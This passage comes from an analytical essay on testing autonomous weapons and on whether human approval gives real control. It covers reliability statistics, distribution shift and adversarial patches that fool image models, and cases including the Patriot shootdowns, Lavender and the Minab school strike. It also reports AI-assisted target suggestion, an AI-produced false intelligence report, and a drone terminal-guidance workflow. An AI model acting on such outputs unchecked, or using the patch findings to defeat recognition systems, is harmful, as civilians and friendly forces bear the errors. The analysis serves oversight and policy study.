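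If every trial used up a $1 million missile, 3,000 trials would cost $3 billion. Testers can avoid most of this expense by flying the weapon's sensor over a range without firing anything, replaying recorded images through the software, or simulating the mission. However, recorded images cover only the places where someone recorded them, and a simulator contains only the situations its builders thought of.

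With older weapons, testers could rely on engineering knowledge as well as counting failures. They knew how the parts of a missile worked, so they could test the fuse, motor and fins separately and calculate how often the whole missile would fail. They have less of this knowledge about learned software. Krause notes that even the designers of a machine-learning model may be unable to explain why it reached a particular decision.

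### Assumptions that war breaks

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions in use match those in the trials, and that nobody is trying to make the weapon fail.

Thousands of images can amount to far fewer independent trials. If a drone photographs 30 lorries 100 times each on one sunny afternoon, the testers have 3,000 pictures. But if the software treats each lorry the same way every time, they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is nearly 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Errors are also linked in use, because drones with the same software share its flaws.

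A bound on a weapon's reliability calculated from trials in a dry summer applies only to dry summers. Running more trials in those conditions does not extend it to snow, smoke or a new front.

The hardest problem in showing reliability beforehand is that the enemy will exploit the weapon's errors. Random trials measure how often the weapon meets a confusing situation by chance, but an enemy who discovers such a situation will create it on purpose. For example, the software might mistake a rocket launcher for a hay wagon only when straw covers the tubes. Testers might see that error once in 10,000 trials, but an enemy who learns of it will put straw on every launcher.

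### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Even an accurate error rate can mislead, because the share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. In an area containing 10 targets and 990 other objects, it will on average flag 9.5 targets and 9.9 other objects, so 51 per cent of its alerts will be wrong. Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that it classifies about 99 per cent of objects correctly.

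| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |

As with the roadside detector described earlier, a crew that examines every alert can tolerate these false alarms because it still has far fewer objects to check. A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would attack the wrong target about half the time.

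For 95 per cent of the alerts to be right in the area with 10 targets, the detector could raise, on average, only half a false alarm among the 990 harmless objects, or about 1 in 2,000. To show that rate by the 3/n rule, testers would have to present it with about 6,000 different harmless objects without getting a false alarm.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If another detector with the same error rates checks each alert, it confirms about 9 of the true ones and 0.1 of the false ones, so 99 per cent of the confirmed alerts are right. But an object that fools one sensor often fools another. A lorry loaded with pipes, for example, may have the outline of a launcher on both radar and camera. If the second detector confirms half of the false alarms for such reasons, 35 per cent of the confirmed alerts are wrong.

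### How learned recognition fails in new conditions

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the software until its answers match the labels, and can use any pattern in the pictures that helps. If most launchers in the pictures stand on sand and most lorries on tarmac, the software may learn to recognise sand instead of launchers. It would then pass a test that uses more pictures from the same collection, but fail when a launcher is parked on a road.

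Engineers call a mismatch between the data used in training and the data met in use "distribution shift". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads that someone imports to Britain, where the vehicles, the weather and even the road layout are different. With x for the picture and y for its correct label, the main forms are:

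- **Covariate shift:** the pictures change, so p(x) changes. Snow covers the fields, or the army fits a camera with different contrast.
- **Label shift:** the proportions of the labels, p(y), change, but each kind of object looks as it did before. Launchers become rarer.
- **Concept shift:** the pictures stay the same, but the correct label for some of them, p(y|x), changes. The enemy starts carrying rockets in ordinary white vans.

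For the detector in the table, label shift alone can raise the share of wrong alerts from 9 to 91 per cent, even if it recognises objects as well as before. Concept shift is harder to deal with, because a sharper picture of a white van would not reveal what is inside.

*SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that detect two kinds of small surface landmine in images, for use with drones and ground robots. The programs ranked differently in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones, and larger models did not consistently cope better with the change. An army that chose the program that did best on its own training ground could therefore buy the wrong one for the war it fights. The study recommends testing in several unfamiliar settings, because a single one may also be unrepresentative.

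How a test groups objects also affects what it can show about reliability. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models, both as supplied and after extra training on civilian drone pictures, on a new set of military images. To make the civilian and military data compatible, the researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class, "vehicle". This is a sensible way to test whether a civilian model can spot vehicles in military scenes, but a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a tank from a bus, which a weapon that selects its own targets would have to do.

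Deliberate interference can change the kind of error as well as the number of errors. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches, which are patterns placed in a scene to confuse recognition software. The patches succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time in familiar conditions against InternVL3-2B, a small model that handles both images and text. In nearly all those cases the model missed the object. On road scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo, which the patches were not designed for, the success rate fell to 35.4 per cent.

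The overall failure rate fell because the model missed objects in only 4.6 per cent of cases, down from 56.7 per cent. But in about 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent, it put the object in the wrong place or took it for something else, and a system relying on the model's output could not detect the error. A weapon making this kind of error could attack a school bus rather than merely fail to find a launcher. More conventional detectors in the same tests still failed mainly by missing objects. The tests used road scenes, so they are little guide to how often a military system would fail, but they show that the overall failure rate can fall while the more dangerous errors increase.

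Radar systems have these problems too. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies objects in radar images, lists some of the field's requirements, including the ability to handle new kinds of target, unseen imaging conditions and different sensors. The software also has to cope with jamming and with targets that change shape, as a tank does when its turret turns.

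### What the directive asks of testers

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures, but it sets no numerical target for reliability. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. These rules apply whatever purchasing route a service uses.

The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains none itself.

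It is reasonable for the acceptable failure rate to vary with where a weapon is used. A rate of 1 in 100 might be tolerable for a weapon that hunts radars in an empty desert, and 300 trials without a failure would support it. Near a town, an army might want 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 such trials. But without a published figure, outsiders can't tell how strict a test a weapon passed.

Changes to a weapon after its first operational tests require further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for "appropriate and tailored" tests of each new operating state, "as directed by the DOT&E", the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent test office. This is looser than the Congressional Research Service's summary, which says that any change to the system's operating state, for example through machine learning,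 requires new tests. The services have a separate duty to test changes to their weapons without waiting for the director's instructions, but as customers they also want the weapon back in use.

An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval cannot enter service until tests have also shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast correction makes reliability harder to prove, because it can leave little new data for testing. If the enemy paints its launchers in a new pattern, engineers might retrain the software within two days, then run thousands of old images through it overnight to check whether the update had broken anything that used to work. But the army might have pictures of only 40 launchers with the new paint. Even if the software identified all 40 correctly, a failure rate of up to 7 per cent would still be plausible.

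### Monitoring a weapon in service

The directive requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. This is a sensible response to distribution shift if someone can notice the shift in time. In service, the pictures have no correct labels, so nobody can simply count the software's errors.

When conditions shift, accuracy estimates based on the software's own outputs, such as its average confidence score, tend to be too high. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows this for radar detectors. An operator who relies on such an estimate may therefore not be warned when the detector is performing badly.

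The paper's alternative compares how often the detector now gives each answer with how often each label appears in its training data, and treats a large difference as a sign of worse performance. If 5 per cent of the training examples were targets and the detector suddenly reports 30 per cent, it is probably failing, but in war the share of targets may really have risen sixfold, for example because the enemy has moved a brigade into the valley. An operator would need other information to tell which had happened.

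A warning also has to come quickly. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared three tools for detecting shift in images taken from above, and measured their speed as well as their accuracy. A tool that needed 500 images and received one per second would take more than eight minutes to raise an alarm. In that time, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about 14 kilometres.

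### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the test office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defence gun failing tests. The office approves operational test plans for the weapons on its oversight list and judges the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth thought some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the fielding of weapons, and that he estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

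GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists the civilian posts the office was authorised to fill:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
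| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had lost between half and two-thirds of its authorised civilian posts, depending on the starting figure. Accounts of the cuts usually give a fall from 126 posts to 30, but the office had since regained 15. The figure of 126 doesn't match GAO's list, which adds up to 89, and Breaking Defense reports that the office had filled only 106 of the 126 posts. Cyber testing was almost back to its former size by January, but the land and air areas, which would cover most ground robots and drones, had 11 posts between them, down from 33.

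The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or had programmes in fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise, which matters when judging whether a drone will withstand jamming.

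In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to demand that Hegseth reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026, *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE*). They wrote that GAO had found that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults, but GAO reported this as the view of DOTE's staff. The staff have an interest in the matter, but they also know best which tests they no longer have time to examine. GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced DOTE's capacity for oversight, though they had also streamlined some processes.

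Oversight of testing is weakest for fast-track purchases. The Pentagon has a "middle tier" route for developing and fielding equipment quickly, and in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on it. The office's staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid some tests. An autonomous weapon bought this way would still have to meet the directive's testing rules, but the service buying it might be the only judge of whether it had. Senator Gallego's warning about hurried tests applies most to these purchases.

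More staff alone would not fix weak testing policies or gaps in test ranges. Another GAO report, from December 2025, found that Pentagon policies for the middle tier and for major weapons largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design develops. Policies for software and urgent purchases did somewhat better. The test office, DOT&E, has described gaps in the ranges where it can test long-range, networked attacks. Congress has told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office. According to LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also includes a framework for assessing AI models, though people will still be needed to carry out the assessments.

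Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security. That is hard to accept for reports written for the public, and POGO, a group that monitors government, found the files still on the site on 17 August, without any links to them. POGO has since posted its own copies.

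### Narrow tasks and open battlefields

Testing works best for a task with few variables. Krause expected autonomous systems to be used first where complexity was limited, and quoted a forecast in British doctrine that automation would be used in "bounded and fast-moving" situations. A ship's defence against missiles fits this description well.

The base rate is favourable for a ship's defensive gun, which might consider only objects as low and fast as the twelve missiles described earlier. Perhaps 9 in 10 such objects are missiles. With the same error rates as the launcher detector, the gun would flag, on average, 8.55 missiles and 0.01 other objects out of every 10, so more than 99 per cent of its alerts would be right. Speed and height are also harder to disguise than appearance, because a missile that slowed to the speed of an airliner would give the crew more time to react. Testers can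 fly targets past the ship at many heights and angles, and they understand the physics of flight well enough to simulate some of the cases they cannot fly.

Weapons with narrow tasks still make mistakes, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Firing at practice missiles measures how often an air defence system stops a missile, but shows little about how often it would attack a friendly jet unless testers also fly many friendly jets through the same airspace, including some with faulty identification equipment.

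A weapon that searches farmland for launchers faces far more variation. Six types of terrain, four kinds of weather, three times of day and five kinds of camouflage make 360 combinations. Running 3,000 trials of each would take more than a million trials, and the list leaves out smoke, damaged vehicles and refugees.

Supporters of such weapons can reply that nobody tests cars on every road. Testers can sample combinations of conditions, look for the ones that cause problems, and restrict the weapon to conditions in which it has performed well. This reply is good if the weapon's performance changes gradually from one condition to the next, but with learned software it may not. An enemy also has a strong reason to look for combinations that the testers skipped.

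They can also object that 1 in 1,000 is an unfair standard, because soldiers make mistakes far more often. If soldiers misidentified 10 per cent of vehicles and software 5 per cent, about 430 trials of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. This comparison takes much less testing than proving that serious errors are very rare, and it is the right test of Arkin's claim that machines could outperform people. But the result holds only for the scenes in the trial. Soldiers who meet something unfamiliar may stop and ask about it, while the software may label it with full confidence in every drone that runs it.

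The type of target matters more than whether the weapon operates at sea or on land. A munition that homes in on military radar signals over an empty desert is more like the ship's gun than the launcher-hunter, although decoys can fool it. Testing can give good grounds for trusting such weapons within stated limits, but not yet for trusting a weapon that searches inhabited areas for vehicles or people by their appearance. Armed forces still have strong reasons to want that weapon. Krause reports the Pentagon's view that the value of autonomy rises sharply with the speed, complexity and danger of a mission, but complexity also makes the tests unreliable.

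Combat use could supply some of the missing evidence, as it does for other weapons, but only if someone finds out what each strike hit. When a drone destroys a vehicle 40 kilometres behind enemy lines, often the only record of the vehicle's identity is the label the drone's software gave it.

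## Whether a human's approval amounts to control

Testing can't find every error, so armed forces rely on a person to catch the rest before a weapon fires. In several attacks, somebody with the authority to refuse approved a strike on a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a school, and the machine was at fault in only some of these cases.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq was descending towards an air base in Kuwait. The crew of a US Army Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display marked the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the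 pilot and the navigator.

The crew knew little beyond what the display showed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave the airmen no warning of it.

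The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a jet starting its descent matched them. The board also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of flight routes, and training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

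Eleven days later, three groups of operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. A Patriot battery near Karbala reported the jet as an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered a launch, and two interceptors killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

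The inquiry's public summary did not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry found soldiers had broken the procedures for preparing to launch. Central Command did not discipline anyone.

The three matching reports were not independent, because both batteries used Patriot equipment and the operators knew what the others had reported. Adding more people to the decision made them more confident but gave them little new information.

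The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile.

Patriot crews engaged 11 objects, nine missiles and two friendly jets, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that this rate led the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to request a separate study of human performance. The system looks very reliable when the two mistaken shootdowns are measured against all 41,000 flights, a rate of about 1 in 20,000. The low base rate of real targets had the same effect here as on the launcher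 detector in the earlier example.

The operators had also lost some of the skills needed to question the display. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened their ability to track aircraft. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen similar false missiles before the war, but that nobody had warned the other operators. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had hardly any evidence that they should.

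### Crews that had the right data

The case of the American cruiser *Vincennes* was almost the reverse. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although it was climbing along a commercial route. The captain, Will Rogers, radioed warnings and got no answer. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

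Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the flight correctly. He suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. An operator had also probably picked up an IFF signal from a military aircraft at the airport and attributed it to the airliner. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, saw the same flight and judged it no threat. Fogarty recommended no discipline for Rogers.

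The crew would have done better to believe the altitude readings on their consoles, so overtrust in the machine does not explain this disaster. The display design may still have contributed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays when he reviewed the investigation.

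Another cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, during a period of attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the combat centre and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. Jets returning to their carrier appeared on the screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly. The crew of the downed jet ejected safely. A second missile passed one to two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

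The *Gettysburg*'s officers also failed to use their power to stop the firing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer running the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigation found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" but added that action at several levels could have prevented it.

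So a person can have correct data, authority, and some time, and still make the wrong decision. Both cruisers were in combat or had recently been, and both crews had reason to expect an attack.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

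The officers said that before authorising a strike on a suspected junior militant, they often spent about 20 seconds on the name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer described his own contribution as a "stamp of approval". The army had checked several hundred names by hand and knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. It then bombed many of the listed people in their homes, often at night and with their families present.

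The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and military rules. No public inquiry has settled which account is right. They partly cover different things, since the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did.

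If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch an error only when the target was a woman. A policeman, a male aid worker or a man with the same name as a militant would pass. Spending longer on the check would not have helped, because the officers needed other evidence of what the man did.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) treats Lavender and Project Maven as decision-support software rather than weapons. An officer approved each target, so a missile launched at someone Lavender had listed would be semi-autonomous under the American definition.

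### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some press reports give about 175 deaths.

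Little of the official American account is public. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike. In July members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on the partisan site Crust News, cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold the findings until after the November elections. No release was known by early December.

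The rest comes from officials who spoke to journalists. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the unpublished investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

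The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems did not exchange information. It also cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven also recommended the school site.

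Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people for the failure. This need not contradict Bloomberg. People left the wrong label in the database, and software that cuts planning from days to minutes could then have led to a strike before anyone found the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

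The school had kept a public website for years, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard. A reviewer with half an hour to search online might have found this independent evidence.

It is not known whether reviewers had half an hour for each suggestion. A thousand suggestions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team reviewing them all could have done little more than read the labels, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each. An armed force that says humans approved its targets should therefore also say how many people reviewed them.

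### Errors that enter before the approval

AI can also mislead people long before they consider a strike. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced with the help of AI, that circulated in the US military in spring 2026. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. An officer asked to approve action against the ship would have seen an intelligence report, with no label on a screen to make them suspicious.

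*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) uses the term "distributed agency" for decisions that people and machines shape together. The term fits these cases better than saying that a machine proposes and a person decides, because software may have selected the evidence, ranked the options and removed most of the alternatives before the person decides. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike and generated plans for the attack.

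### What a real check needs

Extra time helps most when it can bring new information. Another minute might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it. At Minab, spending an extra hour rereading the same database entry would not have helped.

Suppose software lists 1,000 people as militants and is wrong about 100 of them. The table compares three ways of checking the list, with invented but plausible rates for catching errors.

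| Check on each name | Analysts' time | Wrong names caught | Wrong names approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, to confirm the target's sex | 6 hours | 5 | 95 |
| 20 minutes, rereading the data the software used | 333 hours | 10 | 90 |
| 20 minutes, with separate evidence | 333 hours | 70 | 30 |

The second check takes 60 times as long as the first and catches only five more errors. Most of the benefit comes from evidence the software did not use, such as a recent photograph or a source who knows the person.

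Whether an armed force can produce such evidence depends on the workload. Checking all 37,000 names on Lavender's reported list for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of work, but a modern army could easily manage it. The Patriot crew had a minute because the threat appeared to be moving fast, whereas the 20 seconds that +972's sources described resulted from how many people the army wanted to attack, and how soon.

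CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment becomes "procedural" when machines make recommendations faster than people can question them. Judgment can also become procedural at a slower pace if superiors reward the number of targets approved. One officer in Abraham's investigation described constant pressure to produce more targets.

An operator must also be free to refuse. Formal permission to say no gives the operator little control if a refusal brings a reprimand, or if another officer approves the target instead. Refusing can also be dangerous in air defence, where a crew that wrongly holds fire may die. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so they had a strong reason to fire even if they had some doubt.

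An armed force could check its own records for approval that is only nominal. If software is wrong about one target in ten, independently each time, the chance that 100 targets in a row are correct is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. An operator who approves 100 in a row has therefore almost certainly approved at least one wrong target.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, describes accidents in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator's reputation suffers, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

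One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that blame only pilot error leave out that automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

In Elish's moral crumple zone, somebody is blamed unfairly. This differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. An army could even create a moral crumple zone on purpose, by adding an approval button to a system that gives the operator no way to check its output.

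The military cases fit the idea unevenly. The Patriot crews seem especially likely to be blamed unfairly, yet neither American inquiry led to punishment. After the second shootdown, White's father also said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. On the *Vincennes*, investigators praised the machine's data and faulted the crew's reading of it. Their account was accurate, but it could have drawn attention away from the displays. Much of the criticism of the *Gettysburg*'s captain looks fair, because he had better evidence available and the authority to wait.

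The danger at Minab is that "humans approved the strike" will be taken as the whole explanation. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. He is probably right, but that person may have had less chance to prevent the deaths than whoever set the pace of the campaign or failed to update the database. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the fault with the institution. This also guards against commanders evading responsibility by blaming the software for a pace they chose.

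### Whether better procedures are enough

Many of these faults can be fixed without handing the machine's work to a person. A working IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers make the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would also have helped.

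More automation might even have saved the school. Software could compare each proposed target with recent satellite pictures and public websites, and stop the process if it found a playground. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a sensible response as long as the checking software has its own sources, because it will confirm the error if it relies on the database that contains it.

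The reply is weaker where armed forces knew about a fault and did not fix it. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Two decades later, a different IFF fault contributed to the *Gettysburg* shootdown because one shift had not learned of it. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy also cited a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up when a superior is about to make a mistake, although procedures for such backup already existed.

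The Defense Science Board did not think procedures alone would be enough. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also expected future batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which makes the change harder because a crew that takes longer over each track will spare more friendly jets but may let a missile through.

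CNAS (2017) draws lessons for human-machine teaming from the Patriot shootdowns, which seems the right use of them. There are usually options between keeping a system as it is and switching it off. For example, a battery could fire automatically at objects on a ballistic path, which no aircraft can follow, but require confirmation from a second, independent source before firing at anything that flies like a jet.

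### What the cases leave out

These cases became public because human approval failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. When an operator correctly rejects a target, there is no strike to investigate. A wrong approval can also go unnoticed if nobody finds out what the strike hit. The true failure rate could be much lower or much higher than these cases suggest.

They also can't show how well people would have done without the machine. In the same war as the Patriot shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Crootof mentions an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021 that killed 10 civilians after a mistaken identification. Crootof treats Minab as another preventable tragedy of this kind, "with an AI twist."

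Some figures compare people and software directly, but only on one part of the job, identifying objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved a good deal since then. At Minab, recognising a building in a picture would not have been enough, because the question was who now used it.

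*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) made a broader comparison, between American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven. It found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians, and recorded more harm after Maven arrived. This undercuts confident claims that AI targeting had already made strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon started Maven.

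A better comparison would need to record, for every target the software proposed, what the operator knew, how long the decision took, and what any strike hit. It would also need similar decisions made without the software. The central record the Senate committee proposed in June would cover failures and near misses, but researchers would also need the correct refusals and ordinary approvals to calculate a failure rate.

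## Whether the line holds when the link is lost or the software changes

Jamming may cut the radio link seconds after an operator picks a target, leaving a drone to finish the attack alone. Under the US directive, the drone is still semi-autonomous if the military intends it to hit only what the operator picked. But the software that keeps it on the lorry the operator picked after the link fails needs only small changes to pick a different lorry.

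### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. Ukraine has fitted it to many small attack drones, whose pilots fly them by watching video from an onboard camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot often loses the picture just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, describes an attack with a widely used system called VGI-9:

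1. The crew enters a PIN code, without which the targeting function will not work.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed the jammer.
3. The pilot searches the video for a target, checks it in an enlarged picture and switches on the lock.
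4. The software follows the marked point and steers the drone towards it.
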